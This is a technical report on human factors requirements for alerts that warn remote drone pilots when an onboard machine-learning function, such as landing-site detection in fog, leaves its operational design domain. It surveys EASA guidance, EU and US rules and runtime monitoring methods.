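# Human factors requirements for alerts telling remote pilots that an AI system has left its operating domain

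## What it means for an AI system in a drone to leave its operating domain

Engineers build some drone software with machine learning, training a model on examples, such as labelled photographs, instead of writing out its rules. Training and testing cover a limited range of conditions, and the developers' claims about the model's performance hold only within that range. Conditions can change during flight. When the drone leaves the range, or is about to, an out-of-domain alert warns the person responsible for the flight, who may then have to act.

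Requirements for such an alert fall under human factors, the discipline of fitting equipment and tasks to what people can perceive, decide and do. Aviation has extensive human factors guidance, nearly all of it written for pilots in cockpits. Kaliardos, Holbrook and Hobbs (2024), in *Identifying Human Factors Research for Unmanned Aircraft Systems and Advanced Air Mobility*, argue that much of it still applies to drones, such as the requirement that displays be clear and unambiguous. They look for gaps in the guidance where flying from the ground is fundamentally different from flying on board.

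### The remote pilot and the AI functions on board

The remote pilot monitors and controls the aircraft from a remote pilot station, which may be a hand-held controller with a screen or a desk with several displays. *MPATH (Measuring Performance for Autonomy Teaming with Humans) Ground Control Station* (Politowicz, Chancey and colleagues, 2023) describes one such station, MPATH, which is research software that NASA developed to study the human factors of remote operation. The command and control (C2) link connects the station to the aircraft. It carries the pilot's commands up and the aircraft's position, system status and often its camera pictures down. Once the drone is out of sight, the pilot depends on this link for almost all information about the flight.

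A remote pilot also has less direct control than a cockpit pilot. Kaliardos and colleagues point out that the performance of the link can make it necessary for an onboard computer to handle the fast, stabilising part of control. The remote pilot may then be unable to set the bank angle by hand, and instead gives commands to an autopilot. An alert can therefore include only instructions that the pilot can carry out from the station.

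Most of the relevant AI functions do work that a pilot would otherwise do by sight. Landing-site detection searches camera images of the ground for a spot free of people, vehicles and other obstacles. Traffic detection looks for other aircraft so that the drone can keep clear of them. Machine learning can also help choose the manoeuvre to avoid a collision. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) describes a collision-avoidance system in which neural networks compress precalculated advice that would be difficult to store on certified avionics hardware. Camera navigation estimates the drone's position by matching features on the ground from one image to the next, or against a stored map. Each function is weak in different conditions. Open water has few features for camera navigation to match, while a low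 sun may blind a forward-looking traffic camera without affecting a downward-looking one.

### Operational domain and operational design domain

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) describes operating conditions at two levels in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. The operational domain (OD) is the set of conditions in which the whole AI-based system should work as intended. The operational design domain (ODD) applies to a smaller unit called the AI/ML constituent, which consists of the machine-learning model and the hardware and conventional software that prepare its inputs and process its outputs. An ODD is more detailed than an OD. It specifies the range and distribution of each operating parameter, and where the limit on one parameter depends on the value of another. For a camera function, the parameters might include brightness, contrast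 and blur.

An aircraft's flight envelope, the combinations of speed and altitude at which it may fly, illustrates the difference between an OD and an ODD. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, treat the envelope for all phases of flight as the OD. They assign only the takeoff part to a constituent, whose ODD runs from Mach 0 to Mach 0.4 and from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. An airliner in normal cruise is thus inside its OD and outside the ODD of its takeoff function, which is not a problem because the function isn't used in cruise. Developers have too little takeoff data from below sea level to train on, so they restrict the model to altitudes at or above sea level. During takeoff from an airfield below sea level, the aircraft is inside its OD and the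 constituent is inside its ODD, but the constituent has to use something other than the model.

The term ODD has a different meaning for self-driving cars. In the automotive industry, as Werner and colleagues note, it means the operating conditions of the whole system, which is roughly what EASA calls the OD.

Neither domain has exact limits. An ODD only approximates real conditions, and Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) add in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* that some limits, especially the way parameters depend on one another, are almost impossible to define beforehand if they involve complex processes such as weather. Developers can also omit a parameter entirely. In the flight-envelope case, heavily loaded cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 on takeoff, and if the design was meant to serve them, the gap appears only in operation.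 Kaakai and colleagues call data outside the ODD "outliers". They call data "novelties" if they lie inside the ODD as written but would have fallen outside a properly written one, so an alert based strictly on the written limits will not trigger for them.

### How much the pilot has handed over

When an AI system leaves its operating domain, the effect on the pilot depends on how much of the task the system performs. EASA classifies systems by how much authority the human user keeps, meaning the user's ability to make decisions without the system's approval. The table lists the levels in Issue 02, with the remote pilot as the user.

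| Level | What the AI-based system does | Remote pilot's role |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps to gather or analyse information | Full authority: interprets the information and decides |
| 1B | Supports the choice between courses of action | Full authority: makes the choice |
| 2A | Carries out actions automatically under the pilot's direction | Full authority: can check every decision and intervene in every action |
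| 2B | Takes some decisions and actions itself, sharing a picture of the situation with the pilot | Partial authority: monitors and can intervene in every action |
| 3A | Decides and acts by itself | Limited authority: overrides selected decisions when an alert calls for it |
| 3B | Decides and acts by itself | None |

EASA's (2026) summary of its work now lists four broad levels, including a new Level 0 for background processing that has no direct user and no link to a decision. The new level hardly affects the alert, because a Level 0 function has no pilot to inform.

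The table matters most at Level 3A. At Levels 1 and 2, a watchful pilot might catch a bad output without an alert, but at 3A the pilot's authority begins with the alert. EASA's example is an operator who supervises a fleet of drones and ends one drone's flight when alerted. If no alert comes, a 3A system outside its domain works much like a 3B system, but with a person nominally in charge. The level is a fixed label for the most that the system can do, so leaving the domain does not move a 3A function back to Level 1. Only the alert and the procedure behind it can hand the task to the pilot.

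### An invented example: landing in ground fog

The later sections also use this invented example. A multicopter, a drone that hovers on several rotors, is out of its pilot's sight. It descends at 2 metres per second from a height of 60 metres while a neural network processes 10 images a second to pick a clear landing spot. The network's operating domain is daylight without fog. The drone enters ground fog at 40 metres and commits to a landing spot at 10 metres. A wrong choice could injure someone on the ground.

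At constant speed, the drone reaches the fog 10 seconds after the descent begins and the commitment height 15 seconds after that. In those 15 seconds, the network processes 150 images from outside its ODD. To prevent a bad landing, the system must detect the fog and alert the pilot, and the pilot must decide what to do and get a command back to the drone over the C2 link, all within the same interval.

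The drone both chooses the spot and flies to it, so the function is above Level 1. Whether it is Level 2 or 3A depends on whether the pilot can really check and override each choice. That seems unlikely, because a new image arrives every tenth of a second and the pilot has no direct view of the ground. EASA tells applicants who are in doubt to assume the higher level.

"Without fog" is also an imprecise limit. Meteorologists define fog as visibility below one kilometre, which may not matter much to a camera looking at ground 40 metres away. A usable ODD would state the limit in terms closer to the network's input, such as the contrast left in the image. Whether the fog is also outside the OD depends on the limits the operator has set for the whole aircraft. This matters because, for inputs outside the ODD, EASA expects the constituent to have another way to deliver the intended behaviour.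 Outside the OD, the intended function cannot continue, and EASA expects monitoring, combined with alerting and procedures, to keep the operation safe.

### Why this differs from a failure

When a motor stops or a camera goes dark, a part no longer meets its specification, and the alert can name that part. In the fog, the camera still delivers sharp images of the fog, the processor runs on time, and the network works as it was trained to, so a self-test of each component would find no fault. EASA's safety assessment therefore requires developers to list the ways in which a constituent can fail and, separately, to deal with its exposure to inputs from outside the domain.

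An equipment failure can overlap with leaving the operational design domain (ODD). EASA lists sensor failures among the reasons why data from outside the ODD may reach an AI constituent, and an ODD may include equipment health. A camera with a cracked lens has failed, and it also feeds the network images unlike any in training. But existing failure alerts do not cover a drone that leaves its ODD by flying into fog with every part working.

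The network produces an output for any image it receives, even outside its operating domain, and the confidence figure that often accompanies the output can stay high. Suppose the network gives a patch of ground a raw score *a* for "clear" and *b* for "obstructed". A standard formula turns these into a confidence in "clear" of 1/(1 + e^(b−a)). If *a* exceeds *b* by 4, the confidence is 98%, whatever the image. The formula compares the two scores but does not measure how closely the image resembles the training data. Fog may narrow the gap between the scores, which lowers the confidence as it should. But it may also blur a low wall or a crouching person into an even grey patch that scores much like an empty lawn. Designers can add better measures of uncertainty, but this percentage alone is not a safeguard.

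When an AI system leaves its ODD, its output may still be correct. A landing network may pick a good spot in fog, but there is no longer evidence for trusting its choice, because tests inside the ODD show nothing about performance outside it. This makes the alert hard to believe, since the pilot is told that a function is unreliable while its output looks normal, and may well see the drone land safely afterwards. Unlike a motor failure, the condition can also reverse, because the landing function is reliable again once the drone climbs out of the fog.

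A pilot on board would have clues that a remote pilot lacks. Kaliardos and colleagues list the view from the window, background noise that can reveal an engine failure, and the forces and vibrations by which pilots feel turbulence and changes of attitude. They acknowledge that it remains unclear how this loss affects safety and what would make up for it. *Sensational Development* (Darby, 2012) reports on a US Federal Aviation Administration study which notes that missing sensory information has played a part in drone accidents. But the article's main finding is that adding more sensory information may not improve pilots' performance. If so, a richer video feed may not be an adequate substitute for an alert.

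In the fog example, a pilot who happened to be watching the landing camera would probably see the picture turn grey, but would still have to know that fog is outside the network's ODD and that the drone is relying on the network at that moment. Many departures are less visible than fog. Local weather at low altitude can also change over short distances, and flying low leaves the pilot little time to work out the cause.

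### What the pilot needs to learn from the alert

EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and counts alerting, override and recovery among the things that make the human role workable. For an out-of-domain alert, this means the pilot needs answers to three questions.

- **What has changed?** In the example, the drone has entered fog. A message such as "AI fault" would mislead, because it sends the pilot looking for a defect.
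- **What can no longer be relied on?** The choice of landing spot, including any confidence figure shown beside it. The rotors, the autopilot and the C2 link still work, and the pilot needs to know that too, since any way out depends on them.
- **What should the pilot do?** Above 10 metres, stop the descent before the drone commits to a spot. Below 10 metres that answer has expired, and an alert that still gives it is wrong.

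## Which rules and standards apply to the alert

EASA has published guidance on telling users that an AI system is in unsafe conditions, but the guidance is not binding by itself. The binding rules for drone manufacturers and operators either require other alerts, such as one for a low battery, or deal with warnings in general terms. A designer has to work from both, and borrow from the rules for airliner cockpits where neither is specific enough.

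EU regulations are directly binding. EASA also publishes certification specifications (CS), which are technical standards for a category of aircraft, and acceptable means of compliance (AMC), which describe one way to satisfy a rule. Neither is binding on its own, but a specification becomes binding for a particular design when EASA includes it in the certification basis, the list of requirements that the design must meet.

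### EASA's guidance on machine learning

Issue 02 of the concept paper, the March 2024 document that defines the OD and the ODD, ranks below all of these. EASA calls it a first set of usable objectives, not yet definitive or detailed guidance. Applicants can use it to prepare for approval until formal rules exist. It can still gain force in a single project if EASA refers to it in a Certification Review Item, which the agency uses to settle particular questions with an applicant.

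Issue 02 applies to all civil aviation, including drones, but only to AI at Levels 1 and 2. EASA meant it as a baseline to refine later for Level 3, and says Level 3A will need additional human factors guidance. The developer of the landing function in the fog example might therefore follow Issue 02 completely and still lack guidance for the pilot's role.

Two of its objectives apply directly to the out-of-domain alert. (Objectives EXP-04 to EXP-08, covered in the next section, concern the detection itself.) Under EXP-18, the user's training and instructions should include procedures for handling the possible outputs of the ODD monitor and of a second monitor that tracks confidence in the AI's output. A monitor might report that a limit is near, that the drone has crossed it, that conditions are back to normal, or that the monitor itself has stopped working, and the pilot needs a procedure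 for each. The two monitors can also give conflicting outputs. In fog, for example, the ODD monitor may report that the system has left its domain while the network's confidence stays at 98%. The procedure should specify which monitor the pilot follows, presumably the ODD monitor.

In separate provisions, EASA asks the organisations involved to adapt their training to AI, and asks operators to ensure that users' licences and certificates take AI into account. Without such training, a pilot may never have practised the manufacturer's procedure for fog, even if the procedure is good.

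Under EXP-19, which covers the alert itself, information about unsafe operating conditions of the AI-based system should reach users early enough for them to take appropriate corrective action. The wording is close to that of CS 25.1309(c), part of the system safety requirement for large aeroplanes, but uses "should" instead of "must". EASA has in effect extended an established cockpit principle to AI.

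The objective covers only "unsafe" conditions, so it does not require an alert when an airliner in cruise is outside the ODD of its takeoff function. Because information must also be timely, the system may have to alert the pilot before it reaches the limit. Suppose the multicopter's monitor needs so many foggy images to reach a decision that it alerts the pilot at 12 metres, one second before the drone commits to a landing spot. The alert is accurate but comes too late for the pilot to correct the unsafe condition, so the design fails EXP-19.

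EASA offers no anticipated means of compliance for EXP-18 or EXP-19, although it does for most of the neighbouring objectives. It sets no minimum number of seconds, prescribes no alert class and provides no sample message. The objectives on explanations offer some guidance, since EASA treats monitoring results as part of what makes an AI system explainable to its user. Under these objectives, designers should decide when each explanation becomes available, taking into account how urgent the situation is, and should let users ask for more detail. EASA also notes that a real-time explanation does not help in a time-critical situation. For the fog alert, this suggests a short message about the landing function and the action to take, with the measured image contrast available afterwards for a pilot who wants to know why.

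### Failure management, and whether leaving the domain is a failure

Objectives HF-31 to HF-34 are more detailed, but they concern failures. Under HF-31, the system should diagnose a failure and present the pertinent information. EASA suggests complying by telling users what went wrong, why, and how it affects the system's performance or output, using visual or auditory alerts that fit the existing equipment and rules. Under HF-32, the system should propose a solution, such as a backup system, a manual process or another source of information. Under HF-33, it should help carry out the solution by making a proposal and acting once the user confirms it. Under HF-34, it should inform the user that it keeps logs of failures for later analysis.

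HF-33 suits remote piloting well because a pilot who cannot fly the drone by hand could still confirm a proposal to stop the descent and climb. But the confirmation has to travel over the C2 link and takes up part of the 15 seconds available. Other suggestions fit the fog example badly. Under HF-32, EASA wants users to know the expected timeline for restoring normal operation and to have channels for seeking support, but a pilot with a few seconds left can use neither.

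EASA does not say in these objectives whether leaving the domain is a failure. The usual definition comes from its guidance on system safety for large aeroplanes (AMC 25.1309), where a failure is an occurrence that leaves a component, part or element unable to function as intended. Under that definition, whether leaving the domain is a failure depends on how the developer intended the system to function.

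If the limits for the whole aircraft exclude fog, nobody intended the landing function to work in fog, so it has not failed there. The drone is in conditions where it should not be, which is a matter for EXP-19. If the OD includes fog and only the network's ODD excludes it, the constituent should have another way to find a landing spot, perhaps a laser scanner that measures the shape of the ground. If that works, there is still no failure. If the alternative is missing or does not work, the system cannot do something its developer intended it to do, which is a failure in the ordinary sense even if every component passes its self-test.

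The layout of Issue 02 supports this reading, since EASA covers ODD monitoring under explainability and failures in a separate part of the human factors chapter. However, EASA also lists inaccurate predictions among the effects of a failure, and a pilot looking at a bad landing spot has little reason to care whether the network has failed or is outside its ODD. A strict reading would also be awkward, because it would entitle users to a diagnosis and a proposed solution when a camera breaks, but only to "information" when the system is in fog.

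It is probably sensible to treat EXP-19 as the objective that applies to every unsafe departure, and to model the alert's content on HF-31 to HF-33. The diagnosis would then identify the limit the drone has crossed, without suggesting a defect. Developers also need to log departures from the domain, not just failures. Otherwise nobody will be able to work out how often departures occur or how often the alert was justified. EASA's provision on continuous safety assessment, under which organisations are to gather and analyse operational data, is a further reason to log them.

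### Proposals since Issue 02

EASA has begun to turn the guidance into rules under rulemaking task RMT.0742. The task's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, take Issue 02 as the basis for the work. EASA intends to amend regulations including those on unmanned aircraft systems, their operation, their airworthiness and U-space, the European system of traffic services for drones.

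The first result was Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025. The proposal consists of detailed specifications with associated means of compliance and guidance, according to its full title in the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that EASA invited comments from crewed and uncrewed aviation.

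NPA 2025-07 is a general framework and does not by itself change the drone rules. EASA plans a second proposal to connect the framework to the regulations for each part of aviation. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (AIN, 2025) gave 2026 as the expected date for that proposal. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (AVweb, September 2026) reported that the comment period on the first proposal had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to the comments or issued the second proposal.

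EASA's public statements about the first proposal are encouraging but general. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says the problems the proposal addresses include behaviour on data from outside the intended operational domain. It adds that explainability and human-centred design should let operators understand a system's limitations and intervene safely. It also says the framework will initially limit how critical an AI system's function may be, and will not allow safety-related systems to keep learning in service. The ban on learning in service helps the alert because a fixed model is backed by a fixed set of tests, and the ODD monitor does not have to track a model that changes between flights. The limit on criticality could exclude some functions, however good their alerts are.

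NPA 2025-07 covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them (Levels 1 and 2), so it leaves out Level 3A, where the pilot depends most on the alert. EASA addresses that level in Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, released on 3 June 2026 for comments until 12 August. As a draft, Issue 03 has even less standing than Issue 02. The EASA (2026) announcement describes operations in which the human user is remote or not present. The draft also extends the guidance to other AI techniques, including reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and symbolic AI (working from explicit rules and facts). The announcement doesn't give the wording of individual objectives, so developers who cite EXP-19 or HF-31 should check the draft for changes.

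The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots, objects to part of this direction. It told Halldale that humans must remain the only decision-makers, and warned against rules that could grant AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical settings. The ECA also fears that AI systems will stop answering at the limits of their ODD, or invent answers, without telling the user. An out-of-domain alert would address this lack of disclosure but not the ECA's objection to AI authority, because a system at Level 2B or above makes some decisions before any alert appears.

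Formal requirements for a Level 3A alert may be years away. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, says in the same article that EASA expects no approvals at Levels 2 or 3A before 2035. He was discussing flight training, so the schedule for drones may differ.

### How the EU AI Act reaches a drone

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its requirements for high-risk AI systems, in Chapter III, Section 2, do not apply directly to a drone's safety functions, because most of the Act does not apply to products covered by certain existing safety laws. The list of these laws in Annex I includes Regulation (EU) 2018/1139, the basic law of European aviation, and expressly mentions unmanned aircraft and the equipment to control them remotely, so the exclusion also covers remote pilot stations.

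Article 108 of the Act amends the aviation law so that the Commission must take the requirements of Section 2 into account when it adopts detailed aviation rules on AI systems that are safety components. The amended provisions include those under which the Commission makes rules for drones. The duty falls on the Commission, so the requirements apply to drone developers only through later aviation rules. "Take into account" also leaves more room to adapt the requirements than "apply" would. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to Section 2.

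The Act's timetable has also changed. The Council gave final approval to amendments in June 2026 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and the new dates for high-risk duties are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). When an out-of-domain alert becomes mandatory for drone developers depends on the aviation rules, not on these dates.

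Article 14, on human oversight, is the part of Section 2 most relevant to the alert. The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limitations, and to detect and address anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance. In the fog example, a remote pilot could hardly do this without an alert. Overseers must also remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on the system's output, and be able to disregard or override that output. They must also be able to interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state. For a multicopter at 30 metres, hovering might be a safe state, but stopping the motors would not be safe.

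Issue 02 contains a weaker version of that last requirement. EASA suggests that designers may let users switch off an AI function so that incorrect outputs don't distract them. In the fog, switching off the function that chooses the landing spot helps only if the drone also stops descending.

Article 14 sets no response time and does not mention operating domains, so it would add little detail to EXP-19. It could affect Level 3B more, because it calls for effective human oversight while the system is in use, and a Level 3B system has no user during operation. It is still unclear how aviation rules could take Article 14 into account and still permit Level 3B.

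### European drone rules

Two EU regulations are already binding here. Regulation 2019/947 covers drone operations, and Regulation 2019/945 covers the design of many drones. Flights beyond the pilot's sight usually fall into the "specific" category, in which most operators need an authorisation based on a risk assessment. The usual method is the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), whose evidence levels matter mainly for testing. No general rule requires the alert, but an authorisation can make it mandatory for a particular operator. For example, if the operator's safety case relies on the pilot stopping the descent in fog, the authority can make a working ODD monitor a condition of flight.

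Regulation 2019/945 sorts drones into classes, which determine certain alerts they must give. Drones in several classes must warn the pilot of a low battery in time for a safe landing. A drone with geo-awareness, a function that compares its position with airspace limits, must warn the pilot of a possible breach of those limits. It must also warn the pilot when the positioning or navigation system cannot support geo-awareness properly. This last warning closely resembles the out-of-domain alert, since it means the pilot can no longer trust a function because its inputs are inadequate.

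The C2 link rules for classes C5 and C6, which operators use in two standard scenarios, offer another useful model. The pilot must receive one alert when the link is likely to be lost or to degrade enough to compromise safety, and another when it is lost. An out-of-domain alert could follow the same pattern, with one message near the domain's limit and another beyond it. The comparison is imperfect because a receiver can measure signal strength directly, whereas an ODD monitor may have to infer whether images still resemble the training data.

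EASA's special condition for light unmanned aircraft, published in December 2020, covers designs of up to 600 kilograms that carry no people and fly medium-risk operations in the specific category. EASA issues special conditions where its existing specifications do not suit a design, and these bind an applicant once they are part of the basis for approval. The crew interface provisions follow those for small aeroplanes. The remote crew must have the warnings, cautions and normal indications needed to operate the aircraft, and timely, clear information about unsafe system operating conditions.

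This is the closest that the European drone rules come to a binding version of EXP-19. The provision does not mention machine learning, but nothing in the phrase "unsafe system operating condition" limits it to broken equipment. If an aircraft relies on a landing network during descent and meets fog that the ODD excludes, the applicant would have difficulty arguing that this is not such a condition. The special condition would also apply to the multicopter more naturally than any text written for airliners, provided that the aircraft's weight and type of operation are within its scope.

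### The United States and NATO

In August 2025, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed Part 108, a set of rules for routine drone flights beyond visual line of sight. The proposal covers drones of up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kilograms) flying at or below 400 feet. The details here come from the proposal, and any final rule takes precedence where it differs.

The FAA's proposed Part 108 would change who receives the alert. An operations supervisor would be responsible for the overall operation, and flight coordinators would monitor flights and intervene when necessary. The FAA expects highly automated aircraft with simplified controls, which the coordinator would direct by command rather than fly by hand. The alert therefore has to call for an action that the interface offers, such as holding position or diverting to another landing site, rather than tell the coordinator to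 take manual control.

Under the proposal, manufacturers would declare that their aircraft comply with industry standards that the FAA has accepted. Much of the detail about alerts would therefore come from those standards rather than the regulation. This could be quicker than European rulemaking, but a standard helps with the out-of-domain alert only if it covers an AI function that is working normally outside its operating domain.

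NATO's STANAG 4671 is a military airworthiness standard for fixed-wing drones with a maximum take-off weight between 150 and 20,000 kilograms. Member states that adopt it apply it through their military authorities, and it has no force in civil certification. It adapts the European code for small aeroplanes and adds requirements for the control station. Like pilots in a cockpit, the crew must receive warnings of unsafe system conditions so that they can correct them.

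The standard shows that military authorities have already applied a cockpit requirement to a ground control station. It is weaker evidence about AI, because its warning provisions depend on engineers being able to list a system's unsafe states in advance, as they can for conventional systems. The multicopter would also be outside its scope, since NATO has separate standards for rotary-wing drones.

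### Rules borrowed from the airliner cockpit

CS 25.1302 and CS 25.1322 are certification specifications for large turbine-powered aeroplanes. CS 25.1302 requires the equipment that the flight crew use to have controls and information that suit their tasks, and to help them manage the errors they can reasonably be expected to make. CS 25.1322 covers flight crew alerts. Neither applies to a drone unless EASA includes it in the certification basis or the developer adopts it voluntarily. In Issue 02, EASA cites CS 25.1302 as an illustration from airworthiness, and CS 25.1322 as an example of existing rules that an AI system's alerts must agree with.

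They make good models because they deal with what people can notice, understand and do, and most of that is the same at a desk as in a cockpit. CS 25.1322 is also useful because it requires alerts to give the crew the information they need to identify non-normal operation or system conditions and determine the appropriate action, if any. "Non-normal" is wider than "failed", so the rule can cover a network that is working correctly but is in fog, outside its operating domain. The rule also ranks alerts as warnings, cautions or advisories and sets requirements for presenting them, which later sections cover.

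The models have gaps where remote operation or AI changes the task. Airliner rules assume a crew on board, seated at known positions, with no data link between them and the aircraft. They make no allowance for alerts delayed by the C2 link. EASA considers CS 25.1302 and its guidance sufficient only for Level 1A AI, and expects to adapt existing human factors requirements for higher levels.

EASA notes that CS 25.1302 excludes slips, meaning actions that a person did not intend, on the assumption that pilots have the skill to operate their aircraft. But EASA expects that users will have to acknowledge AI outputs and approve actions more often, which makes slips more important. A remote pilot who receives many messages from several drones could acknowledge a fog alert by reflex and silence it without taking in its content. A design could comply with CS 25.1302 even if nobody had examined that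 error.

### The texts compared

| Text | Status | Whom it covers | What it requires of this alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 | Guidance, March 2024; can gain force in a project through a Certification Review Item | Applicants in all civil aviation, AI Levels 1 and 2 | Procedures for monitor outputs (EXP-18); timely information on unsafe conditions (EXP-19); diagnosis, proposed solution, help and logs if there is a failure (HF-31 to HF-34) |
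| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposal; comments closed in March 2026, responses pending in September 2026 | AI that assists or cooperates with people; link to drone rules to follow in a second proposal | Nothing binding yet; general standards on AI assurance, human factors and ethics |
| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Draft guidance, 3 June 2026; comments closed on 12 August 2026 | Adds Level 3 and users who are remote or absent | Nothing binding; developers should check its objectives against Issue 02 |
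| EU AI Act, Article 14 through Article 108 | In force; the Commission must take it into account in aviation rules | Drone developers only indirectly | Ability to understand limits, detect anomalies, override and stop safely |
| Regulation (EU) 2019/947 | Binding | Drone operators and remote pilots | No general out-of-domain alert; an individual authorisation may require one |
| Regulation (EU) 2019/945 | Binding | Drones in the classes it defines | No out-of-domain alert; comparable alerts for battery, geo-awareness and C2 link, depending on class |
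| EASA special condition for light unmanned aircraft | Binding once part of the basis for approval | Drones up to 600 kg without people on board, medium-risk operations | Timely, clear information on unsafe system operating conditions |
| FAA Part 108 | Proposed in August 2025; any final text takes precedence | US flights beyond visual line of sight, up to 1,320 pounds | An action that a flight coordinator can take through simplified controls; details left largely to industry standards |
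| NATO STANAG 4671 | Military standard, effective through adopting states | Fixed-wing military drones, 150 to 20,000 kg | Warning of unsafe system conditions at the control station |
| CS 25.1302 | Borrowed; binding only for large aeroplanes or by inclusion in a certification basis | Equipment used by airliner crews | Information suited to the task and support for managing errors |
| CS 25.1322 | Borrowed, on the same terms | Alerts to airliner crews | Information to identify a non-normal condition and determine the action |

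## How the system detects that it is outside its domain

The out-of-domain alert starts with a monitor, which is software that runs alongside the AI function during flight. The monitor takes a measurement, compares it with a limit, and outputs a status such as inside or outside the domain. Each step can introduce errors, and the choice of measurement determines how much the alert can accurately report to the pilot.

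### What EASA expects the monitor to check

Five objectives in Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper cover detection. Under EXP-04, the system should be able to indicate the level of confidence in its output, based on either measurements or an estimate of uncertainty. Under EXP-05, it should check that its inputs stay inside the ODD in both range and distribution. A value can be within range but rare in the training data. For example, if developers allow landings from dusk to full sun but train the network on very few dusk images, a dusk image will pass the range check even though there is little evidence that the network can handle it.

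Under EXP-06, outputs should stay within specified performance limits, and under EXP-07, within specified confidence limits. EXP-06 is hard to apply literally. Measuring performance means comparing the output with the truth about which patches of ground are clear, and the drone needs the network because it doesn't have that information. Developers will have to check something related, such as whether the output is plausible. Only EXP-07 has an anticipated means of compliance, which does little more than tell developers to compute a confidence level.

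Under EXP-08, the system should record the results of these checks. EASA wants enough data to establish the nature, time and severity of each deviation, and to reconstruct the inputs and outputs during and, where possible, before it. For the multicopter in fog, this means keeping the last few seconds of images in memory and saving them when the monitor triggers. The system should record on board, because the images that reach the pilot over the C2 link may be compressed or incomplete.

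### Limits on measurable conditions

The simplest check sets a lower limit *L* and an upper limit *U* for each condition, and treats a measured value *x* as inside the domain if *L* ≤ *x* ≤ *U*. When the limit for one condition depends on the value of another, the monitor has to check both conditions together. A developer might, for example, allow speeds of up to 10 metres per second in full daylight but only 5 at dusk, when longer exposures blur the picture.

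In *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) tested such limits in flight at the German Aerospace Center (DLR). Their network was meant to detect people on a landing pad so that an air taxi would not land on them. A six-rotor drone stood in for the air taxi and mannequins for the people. The ODD allowed heights of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres per second and a camera within 10 degrees of vertical. It also confined the drone to four overlapping geofences (boundaries drawn on a map). The team chose these values based on the available training data and engineering judgement.

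In October 2022 the team made twelve flights over the same waypoints. Some were deliberately outside the ODD, at a height of 10 or 80 metres, at 15 metres per second, or with the camera tilted by 45 degrees. The flights produced 6,993 images, and the team labelled a random sample of 587 by hand. On this sample, the network's precision (the share of its detections that were correct) was 0.74 and its recall (the share of mannequins it found) was 0.51. When only images taken within the limits on height, speed and camera angle were counted, precision rose to 0.96 and recall to 0.87.

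This is good evidence that a few simple limits can separate conditions where a network works from those where it does not. But most of the flights outside the ODD were far outside it, so they provide little evidence of performance at 52 metres, where a real monitor would have to trigger. All the flights took place at one airfield. A recall of 0.87 means the network missed about one mannequin in eight inside its domain, so the absence of an alert does not mean the landing pad is clear.

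Even a simple quantity such as height above the ground may need some calculation. Satellite positioning gives height above a mathematical model of the Earth's surface, so the DLR monitor subtracted the terrain height on a stored map. If the map omits a building, a drone 25 metres above the mapped ground could be 15 metres above the roof and outside its ODD, while the monitor still shows it inside.

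Other limits are not measured directly. DLR's operating conditions included good weather, but the limit checks covered only height, speed, camera angle and position. The geofence partly substituted for a check on the image background, which the drone also couldn't measure. The background was fairly uniform inside the fence, but beyond the airfield it included grass, trees, streets and cars.

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) had the same difficulty with a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Their written ODD requires distinctive runway markings, a fully visible runway, and clear daylight without fog or rain. Their data contained the aircraft's position and attitude but not weather or lighting, so their ODD monitor checked only whether the aircraft was on a normal approach path.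 Such a monitor would report that the multicopter is inside its domain throughout the fog.

### Comparing images with the training data

If no sensor measures fog, a monitor can look for its effect on the picture. Out-of-distribution detection compares an input with the data used in training and rejects it if the difference is too large. Torens and colleagues reduced each image to four numbers between 0 and 1:

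- **Brightness** is the average grey level, which shows under- or overexposure.
- **Saturation** is the average strength of the colours, which haze can lower.
- **Entropy** measures how widely the grey levels spread, as a substitute for contrast. If *p(i)* is the share of pixels with grey level *i*, entropy is −Σ *p(i)* log₂ *p(i)*. With 256 grey levels its maximum is 8, so the team divided by 8.
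- **Edges** is the share of pixels at which a filter finds a sharp change from their neighbours.

For each property, the team fitted a curve to the values in the training images and looked for a cutoff beyond which there were too few images to trust the network. The simplest rule rejects an image if any one property is past its cutoff. If each of the four cutoffs excludes 1% of ordinary images, this rule excludes between 1% and 4%, depending on how much the excluded groups overlap.

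Separate cutoffs also miss unusual combinations. The Mahalanobis distance, which the DLR team used to deal with this, combines the properties into a single score:

*d* = √((*x* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*))

Here *x* holds the image's properties, *μ* their averages in training, and *Σ* describes how much they vary and how they vary together. The monitor rejects the image if the distance *d* exceeds a threshold. Suppose that brighter training images usually had higher entropy, with a correlation of 0.8. An image two standard deviations above average on both properties would have a distance of 2.1. If its entropy were instead two standard deviations below average, the distance would be 6.3, even though each property would be as far from its average as before. Fog in daylight could produce such an image, bright but with little contrast.

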